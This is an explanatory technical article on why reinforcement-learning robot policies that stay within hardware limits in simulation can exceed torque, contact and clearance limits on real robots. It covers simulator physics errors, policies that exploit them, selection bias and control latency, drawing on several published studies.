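# Why robot policies that are safe in simulation break limits on real hardware

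## How a policy that is safe in simulation can break a limit on a real robot

A robot controller turns sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Engineers now often train controllers for walking robots, arms, hands and drones by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries out behavior and learns to favor what earns a higher numerical score, called the reward. The trained controller is called the policy. Training takes an enormous number of trials, many of which end in a fall or a collision, so engineers usually train the policy in a physics simulator and then transfer it to the real robot.

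A simulated robot and a real one never respond to the same commands in quite the same way. Roboticists call this difference the sim-to-real gap and mostly discuss it as a loss of performance, such as when the robot walks more slowly than it did in simulation or drops an object. The gap also affects safety, because a policy that kept every joint, motor and contact within limits in simulation can exceed those limits on hardware, even though the policy hasn't changed.

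### The training loop

A physics simulator stores the robot's state (the position and velocity of every link) and advances it in small time steps. The review *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives one step as s′ = s + f(s, a)·Δt. The simulator uses the equations of motion f to compute how the action a changes the state s over the interval Δt, then adds that change to s to get the new state s′.

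From the state the simulator computes what the robot's sensors would read. For a four-legged robot this typically means the orientation and turning rate of the body and the angle and speed of each joint, to which engineers add the velocity the operator wants and the policy's own previous command. The policy takes these numbers in and puts out a target angle for each joint. A PD controller, a low-level loop that computes torque from position error and velocity error, then converts each target into a torque:

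τ = K(a − θ) − Bω

Here a is the target angle, θ is the joint's measured angle, ω is its measured speed, and K and B are fixed gains. This loop runs much faster than the policy. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) ran the policy at 50 Hz and the PD controller at 10 kHz on Solo-12, an open-hardware quadruped, so the controller updated the torque 200 times per command.

The simulator applies the torques, solves for the forces between feet and ground, and computes the next state. The reward for that step is usually a sum of terms that reward following the commanded velocity and penalize large torques, abrupt joint accelerations and jumps between successive commands. A learning algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected sum of rewards, and the cycle repeats across thousands of simulated robots in parallel. On one graphics processor, Chane-Sane and colleagues trained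 a policy to walk on flat ground in about an hour and another to climb stairs and obstacles in ten hours.

As Ha and colleagues point out, the joint never reaches the target angle during the motion. The policy uses the gap between the target and measured angles to set a torque, so the torque depends on how the joint moves as well as on the command. In an invented example, K is 30 newton-meters per radian, the joint's torque limit is 18 newton-meters, and the joint moves slowly enough that the damping term is negligible. In the simulator, the target runs 0.5 radians ahead of the joint, and the PD controller computes 15 newton-meters. On the real robot, the policy sends the same command, but friction in the gearbox holds the joint back. The gap grows to 0.7 radians, and the controller computes 21 newton-meters, which exceeds the limit.

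### Physical ceilings and protective limits

A hardware limit is a bound on torque, speed, current, temperature, joint angle, contact force, clearance or balance that the real robot should respect. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, give a typical set for legged machines. They bound the angle, speed and torque of each joint, forbid any contact other than that between feet and ground, and keep the height and tilt of the body within a range. For the joints, software can often read the permitted ranges straight from the file that describes the robot. Chane-Sane and colleagues add a cap on the force at each foot and explain their bounds by the damage they prevent: a blow to the knee or trunk might destroy the robot, and too much torque harms the actuators. (An actuator is the motor with its gearing, springs, electronics and low-level controller.)

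Some limits are physical, so the robot cannot exceed them whatever the policy commands. Every motor has a torque-speed envelope, the set of torque and speed pairs it can deliver, and little torque is available near top speed. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing et al., 2026) notes that battery voltage also drops under load, which cuts the available torque during rapid accelerations, and that motor drivers enforce hard caps on current and voltage. When a motor saturates, it delivers less torque than the PD controller computed. The problem then shows up as a leg that lags behind its target, or as a fall. The same policy tracks its targets without difficulty in a simulator whose motors produce any torque on command.

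Protective limits differ in that the robot can cross them and be damaged. A joint can strike its end stop, a foot can hit the ground harder than its structure tolerates, or a motor winding can overheat. In an experiment in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization* (2025), the hip joint stayed within its range of motion when that range was limited to 40, 25 or 15 degrees. With no limit set, it ran into its mechanical stops, which visibly disturbed its path. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) describes a penalty on knee angles past a threshold, to keep the knee from flipping the wrong way, and another on squared torque, to protect the actuators. Temperature is harder to manage because heat accumulates. A torque that is harmless for a second may overheat a motor over several minutes, and a hot motor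 also responds differently to the same command.

Torque has both a protective limit and a physical ceiling. The rated torque may be well below what the motor can briefly produce, so a gear can fail under a load that the motor can easily deliver. A measured torque above the limit is therefore always a breach of a protective limit, whereas a commanded torque above the physical ceiling appears on the real robot only as tracking error. Detecting these two problems requires different instruments, and a log of commands alone is not enough to tell them apart.

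### The constrained problem

Engineers can write limits into the reward as penalties, but a policy may then accept the penalty wherever the task pays enough. Constrained reinforcement learning keeps the two apart:

maximize J(π, p) subject to C(π, p) ≤ d

Here π is the policy and p is the dynamics, which give the probability of each next state. J is the expected sum of rewards. C is the expected sum of costs, where a cost is a number assigned to unsafe steps, and the budget d is the largest value of C allowed. Both sums discount step t by a factor of γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. For a robot with several limits, Kim and colleagues give each limit its own cost and budget.

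A policy can satisfy this condition and still occasionally cross limits, even in the simulator. Kim and colleagues assign a cost to each step outside the permitted range and convert a tolerated probability q per step into a budget, d = q/(1 − γ). With q at 1% and γ at 0.99, the budget is 1. They would prefer a probability of zero for the worst events, but found that hard to satisfy when outcomes are random, so they used a small value. The choice of cost also matters. Under their scheme, one joint out of twelve beyond its torque limit adds a cost of 1/12, whether it exceeds the limit slightly or by half. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), which uses the two-legged robot Bolt, instead defines the cost as torque minus limit, so a larger excess adds more cost.

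Chane-Sane and colleagues replace the budget for violations with a cut to all future rewards whenever the robot violates a limit. The cut grows with the size of the violation. Collisions and foot forces can reduce future rewards to zero, while torque violations reduce them by at most 5% early in training and 25% by the end. On flat ground in simulation, their policies exceeded the torque limit on at least one joint 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing constrained method. A policy described as safe in simulation can therefore still violate limits some of the time, and that rate differed more than tenfold between these two constrained methods.

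All these figures hold under one particular p. During training only simulated dynamics are available, so the algorithm checks C(π, sim) ≤ d. The robot's owner needs C(π, real) ≤ d, and the first inequality does not imply the second. The policy and the cost function are the same in both cases, but the sequence of states changes. Each command leads to a slightly different next state, the policy responds with a different command, and the two runs drift apart until one enters a region where costs accrue. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) states the problem in these terms and bounds the real cost by the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch between the two dynamics.

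The constrained problem also doesn't reward a safety margin. If a faster gait causes some torque violations, the highest-scoring policy uses its whole cost budget, d, and any modeling error that underestimates the cost then pushes the real cost above d. Training can also favor policies that exploit the simulator's errors, which makes such underestimates more likely than chance would suggest. From here on, "constraint violation" means a run in which the robot crosses a hardware limit or its accumulated cost exceeds the budget.

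### Sources of the gap

Aljalbout and colleagues trace the gap between simulation and reality to many causes. Most simulators model a motor's torque as instantly proportional to the command, while real actuators have dead zones, play in the gears and lag. Power electronics and communication between components cause further delays, which add to latency, the time from a change in the robot's state to the arrival of a command that responds to it. Sensor noise is irregular and depends on motion and temperature, yet many simulators model it as a fixed bell curve. Simulators also reduce touching surfaces to points, springs and simplified friction laws, but real materials deform, and their friction changes with sliding speed. Aerodynamic forces depend on parameters that are hard to measure and on turbulence that simplified models cannot fully capture. The review also lists batteries, as well as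 wear and heat, which change the robot after engineers have measured it.

### Three remedies

Domain randomization trains a policy across many simulators whose parameters, such as mass, friction, motor strength and latency, are drawn from chosen ranges, in the hope that a policy that copes with all of them will also cope with the real robot. Plain domain randomization applies the safety condition to the average cost across simulators. As and colleagues give this as one of two reasons the method tends to underestimate real cost; the other is the simulators' limited precision. Suppose the cost budget is d. If half the simulators produce a cost of zero and the other half a cost of 2d, the average is d and the policy passes, but a real robot that behaves like the worse half incurs twice the budget.

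System identification means fitting the simulator's parameters to measurements from the real robot. If the simulator's equations leave out an effect, no parameter value can supply it, so engineers may add a residual model, a learned correction for the missing effect. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Zhao, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2020) cautions that a robot's parameters can vary significantly with temperature, humidity and wear, so a good fit can become inaccurate over time.

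Online adaptation uses data gathered while the robot runs to update the policy or its estimate of the dynamics. In a version common on legged robots, an additional network condenses recent motions and commands into a few numbers that represent current conditions, such as friction or payload, and the policy takes these numbers as extra input. The correction can only come after the data, so the foot has to slip before the estimate of friction can fall.

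Engineers often combine these methods with zero-shot transfer, which means running a policy on hardware without further training on real data. Papers use the term differently. Zhao and colleagues class randomization and identification as one-shot techniques, while *SPiDR* applies "zero-shot" to policies trained with randomization.

### Grades of evidence

The most informative experiments measure the same limit in simulation and on the real robot. As and colleagues did this with a remote-controlled race car (five real trials) and a Unitree Go1 quadruped (ten). Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it on both machines. The trials are few, but because the policy and the measured quantity were the same in simulation and on hardware, the change in dynamics is the natural explanation.

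Other experiments measure the limited quantity, such as force or current, only on hardware. These measurements can show that the real robot crossed a limit, but not whether the policy was already crossing it in simulation. If it was, the cause is a missing or loose constraint, and better simulated physics would not have helped.

The weakest evidence that a policy broke a limit is a fall, shaking or breakage, because the violation usually has to be inferred. In the Go1 trials, a policy trained with RAMU, an existing method for robust safe learning, followed its commands in about 12% of runs at its default settings and fell in the rest. Those falls show directly that the robot broke a limit on balance, but they are poor evidence about torque, speed or contact force, since a saturated motor, a slipping foot or a late sensor reading can each cause a fall. Breakage is somewhat more informative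 because it shows which part failed, though the part may have failed from wear that built up under earlier policies.

The absence of falls is weak evidence too. Success rates are the usual measure of transfer, but Aljalbout and colleagues warn that these rates do not show where or why a transfer went wrong. A robot can complete every trial while overloading a gearbox each time, and without a torque log nobody would know until the gearbox broke.

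## Policies that rely on errors in the simulator's physics

A simulator exploit is behavior that scores well only because the simulator's physics is wrong. Every simulator contains errors, though many barely affect a given task. Training makes these errors more dangerous because it reinforces any behavior that raises the score, whether through good control or a mistake in the contact model. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that transferring a policy that relies on these errors to a real robot can endanger the robot, its surroundings and anyone nearby.

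### Sliding along walls

In one study of a wheeled robot, the effect of the error was unusually easy to isolate because the error was a single rule that researchers could switch off. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) studied Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. The robot has to use a camera and a position sensor to reach a point given by its distance and direction. At each step the policy turns the robot 30 degrees, drives it 0.25 meters forward or stops it. A run succeeds if the robot stops within 0.2 meters of the goal.

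When the simulated robot drove into a wall, Habitat moved it along the wall instead of stopping it. Many simulators and video-game engines use the same rule because it makes control smoother for human players. Habitat's distance measurement increased the advantage a robot gained from this error. It counted each step as the straight line between its start and end, so a robot that slid around a corner got credit for a path through the wall. Some of these paths were shorter than the shortest route a real robot could drive.

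Kadian and colleagues trained nine policies, three with sliding on and no noise in the robot's movements, and six with sliding off and some noise. They then set up cardboard obstacles in a lab room in three layouts, scanned each layout in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat. Each policy drove the same five routes per layout three times on a real LoCoBot (a low-cost wheeled robot) and three times in the scanned copy, for 810 runs in all.

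With sliding on, success in simulation barely predicted success on the robot. Eight of the nine policies succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success rates on the robot varied widely. The correlation between the two rates was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The team then tested sliding on and off in the simulator, each with eleven levels of movement noise, without retraining any policy. The best combination, sliding off with no noise, raised the correlation to 0.844. The correlation for SPL, a score from 0 to 1 that combines success with the directness of the path, rose from 0.603 to 0.875.

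Those gains are probably somewhat overstated. The team used the same nine policies to choose the best of 22 settings and to calculate the correlation it reports, and nine points give only a rough estimate. The original correlation of 0.18 was also low partly because nearly all the scores were close to 1, which left little variation to correlate.

At a real wall, the LoCoBot's bump sensors stop the robot on contact, so a policy that keeps driving forward to slide along the wall makes no progress. Each contact breaks the limit on clearance. Kadian and colleagues capped collisions at 40 per run to protect the robot, and found that the robot was typically stuck in runs that went beyond that number. *Out of the Box* (2021), which also ran Habitat policies on a LoCoBot, reports that robots tended to get stuck when they tried to slide as they had in simulation.

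Kadian and colleagues write that such policies "fail disastrously" in the real world, but their own averages show a less severe failure. The three policies trained with sliding on scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on SPL in simulation and between 0.58 and 0.64 in the real room. The other six averaged 0.55 in the real room, though the best of them reached 0.74. Sliding inflated the first group's simulated scores but didn't make that group worse than the rest overall, at least in this room. An engineer who relied on the simulated scores would have expected the robot to get through in places where it hit a wall.

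### Errors in contact solvers

Habitat's sliding rule was a deliberate simplification. Simulators for legged robots and arms contain subtler errors, which come from how they compute contact forces. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes practical contact models as phenomenological, meaning they reproduce how contacts behave without modeling the atomic repulsion that causes this behavior. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) reimplements the main methods in a single code base and compares the errors each introduces.

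Rigid contact can be described by three laws. Under the Signorini condition, surfaces can push each other apart but never pull each other together, and the contact force drops to zero once they separate. Coulomb's law limits friction to the friction coefficient μ times the normal force (the force pressing the surfaces together). Under the maximum dissipation principle, friction at a sliding contact removes as much energy as it can, so it acts directly against the motion. There is no general, reliable method for solving contact problems with all three laws enforced, and most simulators relax at least one.

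Even a solver that respects all three laws can add energy when it corrects penetration. A fast-moving foot can end a time step slightly inside the floor, and the simulator corrects this by adding an upward speed proportional to the depth divided by the step length. Suppose a loose part sinks 2 millimeters into the floor and the step is 1 millisecond. Removing the whole overlap in one step requires a speed of 2 meters per second, enough to throw the part about 20 centimeters into the air. If the solver removes only a fifth of the overlap per step, the speed is 0.4 meters per second and the part rises about 8 millimeters. In both cases the part gains energy that no motor supplied, and a policy rewarded for jumping or running could learn to use it.

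Some simulators soften the contact instead, so that force rises gradually with overlap. Real materials do give a little, but Le Lidec and colleagues found that MuJoCo, a simulator popular in reinforcement learning, sets the softness to make the equations easier to solve and has no physical basis for the value. MuJoCo also applies it along the surface, where it weakens dry friction. In their simulation of the Solo-12 quadruped standing under a sideways push, feet that should have stayed still oscillated along the floor. (Softness changes the size of impact forces too, which matters most for arms and hands.)

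Some simulators also compute friction inaccurately. Under Coulomb's law, the maximum friction is the same in every direction, so the limits form a circle. The solver that Bullet, ODE, PhysX and DART have commonly used replaces the circle with a square, because flat edges are easier to compute with. The square's corners are √2 times as far from the center as its sides, so a foot pushing toward a corner gets up to 41% more grip than Coulomb's law allows. The friction on a sliding object also tends to point toward a corner instead of directly against the motion. In a test by Le Lidec and colleagues, a cube that should have slid in a straight line drifted sideways. A walking policy could gain grip in such a simulator by turning its feet.

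MuJoCo and Drake keep the circular friction cone but relax the Signorini condition for sliding contacts, so the floor can push on a foot that has already left it. The gap is Δt·μ·v, where Δt is the time step and v the sliding speed. At 1 meter per second, with μ at 0.8 and a step of 5 milliseconds, the foot slides 4 millimeters above the floor. The upward force does work on the foot as it lifts, adding energy to a motion that friction should only slow. A sliding cube bounced in this model and lost energy at the wrong rate, and its path error grew in proportion to the time step. RaiSim restores the Signorini condition, but its friction no longer points exactly against the motion, so it removes too little energy and the cube slides too fast. In either kind of simulator, a policy may learn to drag its feet because doing so takes less energy than it should.

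Le Lidec and colleagues ran one Solo-12 controller under several contact models to see how much these errors matter for walking. On flat ground with good grip (μ = 0.9), the robot's speed hardly depended on the model. On bumpy, slippery ground (μ = 0.3), the speeds under different models diverged quickly. The controller planned its steps by optimization and wasn't trained in any of the simulators, and the team used no real robot. The experiment is therefore evidence about model error rather than exploits, but it does show that the risk is concentrated in sliding contacts.

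System identification removes only part of this error. *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues, 2017) fitted six common contact models to recordings of real impacts. The fitted models still failed in characteristic ways, and their parameters were hard to interpret physically.

### Early evidence from evolved controllers

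Roboticists recognized the problem long before deep reinforcement learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021) credits Rodney Brooks with an early warning about controllers that overfit to effects found only in simulation. Much of the early work came from evolutionary robotics, in which an algorithm scores a population of controllers, keeps the best, alters them at random and repeats. In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey built a simulator of the two-wheeled Khepera robot from measurements of the real one. They used it to test whether careful validation and proper treatment of noise would let evolved controllers transfer to the real robot.

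Jakobi later proposed "minimal simulations", which model only the few features a behavior needs and hide everything else in an "envelope of noise". If an unreliable effect changes at random from trial to trial, a controller that depends on it scores badly and evolution discards it. The method resembles domain randomization, which came later. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) credit it with some success on a walking robot, but object that Jakobi gave no general method for choosing what to randomize or by how much, so each new robot needed a lot of tuning.

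Their own experiment measured the gap more completely than most later work. They used a small quadruped with eight motors, whose gait depended on only two numbers, and scored each gait by the distance covered in 10 seconds. Over ten runs of the optimizer, the best simulated gait covered 1,294 millimeters on average in the Bullet simulator and 411 millimeters on the robot. The real distances varied widely, with a standard deviation of 425 millimeters. Mouret and colleagues mostly blamed contact models that handled slipping poorly, along with fast, unstable gaits that amplified small errors. (Bullet also idealizes motors, which mattered on the Minitaur quadruped.)

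Because the gaits varied by only two numbers, the team could map the distance traveled across nearly the whole range, using 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in simulation. The simulated map had four main peaks, while the real one seemed to have a single important peak. Many gaits covered more than 900 millimeters in both, and in that region the simulated and real motions looked alike. The simulator was therefore good enough to find a usable gait, but an optimizer that used only simulated distance could still end up on a peak that didn't exist on the robot.

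Mouret and colleagues responded by estimating which gaits the simulator modeled accurately. Their algorithm ran about ten gaits on the robot, compared each with its simulated motion and predicted the mismatch for untested gaits. It then searched for gaits with a long simulated distance and a small predicted mismatch. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) reports that a gait found this way walked 1.19 meters in simulation and 1.09 meters in reality. The search gave up some simulated distance, since the best gaits in simulation covered about 1.5 meters. These experiments are evidence that gaits can exploit simulator errors, but they measured distance rather than torque or contact force, so they provide only indirect evidence that such gaits break hardware limits.

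### Why the best simulated policy looks better than it is

Choosing the best of many candidates on imperfect scores produces an optimistic result even when the errors are unbiased. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimization bias. They consider domain randomization with n sampled simulators, and define the bias as

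b = E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

Here θ stands for the policy's weights, Ĵₙ(θ) is the policy's average score on the n sampled simulators, J(θ) is its average score over the whole distribution, and E averages over possible samples. The value of b cannot be negative because, in any sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the policy with the highest J(θ). That policy's score averages out to its true value over possible samples, so the highest score must average at least as much.

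The same argument applies to costs, with the lowest estimated cost in place of the highest score. Suppose the cost budget is 5 and training produces 1,000 policies, each with a true cost of 10. The simulator's estimate of each cost has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A policy picked at random has a 0.6% chance of appearing to meet the budget. But the lowest of the 1,000 estimates is on average about 3.5, which is 3.24 standard deviations below the true cost. A policy chosen for that estimate appears to be well within the budget, but its cost on the real robot is 10, twice the budget.

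In real training, successive versions of a network resemble one another and share many of their errors, so 1,000 policies amount to fewer than 1,000 independent draws. But training also searches for higher scores, so it can reach an error that random sampling would rarely hit.

Averaging over more simulators helps when their errors are independent. With 16 simulators in the example, the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 and the lowest apparent cost rises to about 8.4, so no policy comes close to passing. Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias cannot grow, on average, as the number of simulators increases, and they base a training method on this result. The method compares each candidate policy with others trained on different samples of simulators, and keeps training on larger samples until the estimated loss in score is small enough.

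The result covers only errors that differ between the sampled simulators. If all 16 share the contact solver that causes the error, the average contains the full error and the apparent cost stays at 3.5. Randomizing floor friction in Habitat would have left the wall-sliding rule in every copy. Muratore and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their estimate assumes the real system lies within the range of simulators, which nobody can guarantee for a physical machine.

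The paper's hardware tests used two balancing machines. One tilts a plate to center a ball, and the other moves a cart to keep a pole upright. Policies trained on a single simulator solved both tasks in simulation, but on hardware they succeeded in only two trials with the ball and none with the pole. Policies trained with domain randomization transferred in most cases. This contrast fits the theory but doesn't prove that the failed policies had exploited simulator errors. The paper lists a wrong friction value for the first machine and a worn plastic gear in the second as suspected causes, and either could also disrupt a controller that wasn't trained in simulation.

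### Telling an exploit from ordinary model error

Ordinary model error affects any controller that enters the affected conditions. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, a hand-designed gait slips as well. An exploit arises when training moves the policy toward conditions where an error in the simulator increases the reward. Engineers can estimate the damage from ordinary error in advance, based on the size of the error, and add a margin. This is less reliable for exploits, because a small error that seemed harmless can come to dominate the policy's behavior. If engineers correct that error and retrain, the new policy may exploit a different one.

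The results of Kadian and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. Besides the lab room, they tested all nine policies in a large set of scanned homes and offices, in simulation only. Turning sliding off lowered SPL by an average of 0.27 for the three policies trained with sliding and 0.17 for the six trained without it. Well over half of the drop therefore appears even in policies that had no chance to learn the exploit, because sliding helps any policy that happens to touch a wall. The remaining 0.10 is consistent with learned exploitation, but the two groups also trained with different amounts of movement noise, which could account for some of it.

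Running the trained policy in a second simulator is an easy check before any hardware run. Engineers don't retrain the policy, and they compare its constraint violations in the two simulators. The second simulator has to simplify contact differently, or it will repeat the error. MuJoCo and Drake, for instance, relax the same law for sliding contacts, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a policy that drags its feet is safe. If the results differ, the second simulator may be the one that is wrong. But if a simple hand-designed controller behaves the same in both and only the learned policy changes, an exploit is the more likely explanation.

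Shortening the simulator's time step can show whether a policy relies on numerical errors. The policy should keep issuing commands at the same rate while the simulator takes, say, twice as many steps between them. If the 4-millimeter gap under a sliding foot shrinks to 2 millimeters and the policy performs much worse, it was relying on the gap. If it performs about the same, it may still rely on errors that don't depend on the time step. For example, Habitat's robot would slide along walls at any time step, and a wrong friction coefficient would stay wrong.

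Replaying commands can show where the physics first goes wrong. Engineers record the motor commands and starting state of a real run, feed them to the simulator and look for the moment when the two motions separate. If they separate as a foot starts to slip, friction is the first thing to check. The policy doesn't react during replay, so its corrections can't mask the error. For a walking or balancing robot, the comparison works only over short stretches, because tiny differences in the starting state soon make one robot, real or simulated, fall. To show that training steered the policy toward the error, engineers also need to replay a hand-designed controller. If the simulator reproduces that controller's motion well but the learned policy's motion badly, the simulator's errors lie in the kinds of motion that training led the policy to use, much as Bullet's did for the gaits that Mouret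 and colleagues mapped.

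## Control delay and sensor noise on the Minitaur quadruped

Bullet, the simulator in which Mouret and colleagues' gaits performed better than they did on the real robot, idealizes motors and sensors as well as contact. Its motors settle at their targets without vibrating, and its sensors measure every movement without delay. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) found in *Sim-to-Real* that both simplifications mattered when they trained policies for the Minitaur, a small quadruped made by Ghost Robotics.

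The Minitaur has two motors per leg and no gearboxes. A microcontroller reads the sensors and runs the PD controller, but it is too weak to run a neural network, so a second computer runs the policy. Sensor readings have to travel to that computer and commands have to travel back to the microcontroller.

Tan and colleagues first trained a walking policy in Bullet's standard simulation, with a reward for forward speed and a penalty for energy use. The policy walked slowly in simulation, but on hardware the robot fell immediately. Through further experiments, they traced such failures to particular errors in the simulator.

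### Bullet's position control

A real PD controller uses the angle and speed it has just measured, whereas Bullet's position control works backward from the end of the time step. For a motor that should come to rest at the target angle a, it solves for a torque that will satisfy

K(a − θ′) − Bω′ = 0

where K and B are the gains, and θ′ and ω′ are the angle and speed the joint will have once the step is over. A real controller can't do this, because it has no measurement of the future.

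A hypothetical joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m², turning at 1 radian per second, shows the difference. K is zero, B is 300, and the controller updates every 10 milliseconds. The real controller computes a braking torque of 300 newton-meters and holds it for the whole interval, which leaves the joint turning backward at 2 radians per second. The next update sends it forward at 4, and the oscillation keeps growing. In Bullet, the only final speed that satisfies the equation is zero, so the joint stops whatever the value of B. Tan and colleagues therefore warn that motors with large gains can remain stable in simulation but oscillate in reality. They also suspect that this motor model made the simulated joints sluggish, which would explain the slow walk.

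They replaced it with a model of an electric motor under an ordinary PD controller, including the way torque levels off at high current. When they commanded a single motor to follow a sine wave, the simulated and measured motions agreed. They also took a Minitaur apart to measure and weigh its links.

### Measuring latency and adding it to the simulator

Many simulators advance the physics only after the policy has returned a command. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that simulated time therefore stops while the policy computes, whereas a real robot keeps moving, so the command it receives is based on an out-of-date measurement. *Physical AI* (2026) approximates the total latency as the sum of the delays in perception, state estimation, the policy, communication and actuation.

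To measure the latency, Tan and colleagues sent a motor a voltage pulse that lasted one time step, just enough to move it slightly, and timed how long the sensors took to report the movement. The latency was 3 milliseconds for the microcontroller's PD loop and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds for the policy's loop, which ran through the second computer.

To reproduce this delay in Bullet, they stored timestamped sensor readings and gave the policy an old reading instead of the current one. The delayed time usually falls between two stored readings, so they interpolated. For example, with a latency of 17 milliseconds and readings every 6 milliseconds, the policy receives five-sixths of the reading from 18 milliseconds ago plus one-sixth of the reading from 12 milliseconds ago.

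*QuadKAN* (2025) still uses this method, interpolating a buffer of past joint and body readings, and delays the camera images separately. *KiRAS* (2026), also for a quadruped, randomizes the delay on commands between 0 and 15 milliseconds. In *Booster Gym*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) commanded a joint on the Booster T1 humanoid to move by 0.1 radians and saw the first movement 9 to 12 milliseconds later. The policy itself needed less than 1 millisecond. They then trained with latencies from 0 to 20 milliseconds, a range that extends above the measured delay.

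Cheaper robots can have much longer delays. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, measured a delay of 76 milliseconds on the Mini Pupper 2, a $300 quadruped. They sent its motors sine waves at different frequencies and found the time shift that best aligned the commanded and measured positions. This figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because a pulse or step test measures only the time until the motor starts to move, while a sine-wave test also includes the time it takes to reach its target.

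### How much delay a feedback loop tolerates

When a joint swings back and forth, a delayed torque meant to slow it may arrive after the joint has reversed, and would then speed it up. The delay at which this makes the control loop unstable is called the delay margin.

The following calculation is an illustration, and its gains are not the Minitaur's. Take a joint with an inertia of 1 kg·m², K = 2,500 and B = 70. (Roboticists usually write these gains as kp and kd.) Without delay, this loop is stable, as it would be for any positive gains. Now suppose the joint vibrates at Ω radians per second. The PD controller responds with a torque of √(K² + B²Ω²) for each radian of swing. That torque alone would make the joint swing by the same amount divided by Ω². The ratio of returned swing to original swing is therefore

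√(K² + B²Ω²) / Ω²

The ratio falls as Ω rises, and it equals 1 at about 77 radians per second, or 12 swings per second. This is the crossover frequency. Here the controller returns the vibration at full size, so whether it damps or sustains the swing depends only on timing. The damping term gives the loop some time in hand, measured as an angle called the phase margin:

arctan(BΩ/K) = arctan(70 × 77 / 2,500) ≈ 65 degrees, or 1.14 radians

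A delay of T seconds uses up ΩT radians of it. The margin is gone when T = 1.14/77, which is about 14.7 milliseconds.

This joint is stable at a latency of 3 milliseconds. At 15 milliseconds it is just past the stability limit, and a vibration doubles in roughly three-quarters of a second. At 19 milliseconds the vibration doubles about every 65 milliseconds. It can exceed torque limits well before it looks large, because a swing of 0.01 radians at the crossover frequency takes about 60 newton-meters of torque. On a real robot, the vibration stops growing when the motor saturates or a part fails.

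The Minitaur's PD controller could therefore react much more strongly than its policy before becoming unstable. The policy also forms a feedback loop, because a change in measured tilt changes the leg commands, and its effective gain is how strongly it learned to react during training. A simulator without latency doesn't penalize strong reactions. Tan and colleagues write that the missing latency makes a controller's stable range much larger in simulation than on hardware, and that policies often begin to oscillate on the robot and eventually fail.

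Softer control tolerates more delay. Cutting K to a quarter and B to half of their values in the example halves the crossover frequency and doubles the delay margin to 29.5 milliseconds, but the joint also responds half as fast. The robot also holds each policy command until the next one arrives, which adds half a step of delay on average, or 10 milliseconds for a policy that runs at 50 Hz.

### Which repairs worked

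With the new motor model and latency, training from scratch produced a gallop instead of a slow walk. The gallop reached 1.34 meters per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. Tan and colleagues then used a trot to test which changes had mattered. They supplied a rhythmic leg motion for the trot, which the policy could adjust by up to 0.25 radians. Without the policy's corrections, the real robot lost its balance and sat down on its rear legs.

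The team compared three groups of controllers. The first trained in standard Bullet. The second trained there with random pushes of 130 to 220 newtons, each lasting 0.06 seconds, every 1.2 seconds. The third trained with the same pushes in the improved simulator. For each group, the team trained 100 controllers with different settings and random seeds, then ran the three with the highest simulated reward three times each on the robot.

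All the chosen controllers did well in simulation. On the robot, the first two groups performed poorly, and only the third scored about as well as it had in simulation. Training with pushes did not make up for an inaccurate motor model and missing latency in the simulator. Tan and colleagues report that controllers failed on the robot if either fix was missing from training, but they give no figures for the separate tests.

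The nine runs in each group used only three controllers, chosen by simulated reward, which favors controllers whose simulated reward overstates their real performance. All three groups were selected this way, so the selection can't easily explain why only the third succeeded. The comparison doesn't show whether randomizing latency in standard Bullet would have helped, because pushing the robot's body disturbs it differently from delaying a sensor reading.

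The team also tested domain randomization in the improved simulator. At the start of each training episode it drew a new value for each of these quantities:

| Quantity | Range in training | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80–120% | Measured, so fairly narrow |
| Motor friction | 0–0.05 N·m | Measured |
| Inertia | 50–150% | Estimated from each link's shape and mass |
| Motor strength | 80–120% | Wear |
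| Control step | 3–20 ms | Irregular timing on the policy's computer |
| Latency | 0–40 ms | Irregular timing on the policy's computer |
| Battery voltage | 14.0–16.8 V | State of charge |
| Ground friction | 0.5–1.25 | Rubber feet on various carpets |
| Tilt sensor bias | −0.05 to 0.05 rad | Typical sensor error |
| Tilt sensor noise (standard deviation) | 0–0.05 rad | Typical sensor error |

Randomization narrowed the gap further. Pushes and varied parameters had similar effects, so the team reported them together. In simulation, controllers trained with randomization had a lower average reward, but their results varied less when the robot's properties changed. Tan and colleagues concluded that engineers should use randomization only when necessary.

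Removing sensor inputs also helped. One version of the policy received 12 inputs: the body's roll and pitch, the turning rates about those two axes, and the eight motor angles. The other received only the four body measurements. The 12-input policies scored higher in simulation but lower on the robot. With four inputs and randomization, the robot trotted more than 3 meters and stayed upright to the end in all nine runs.

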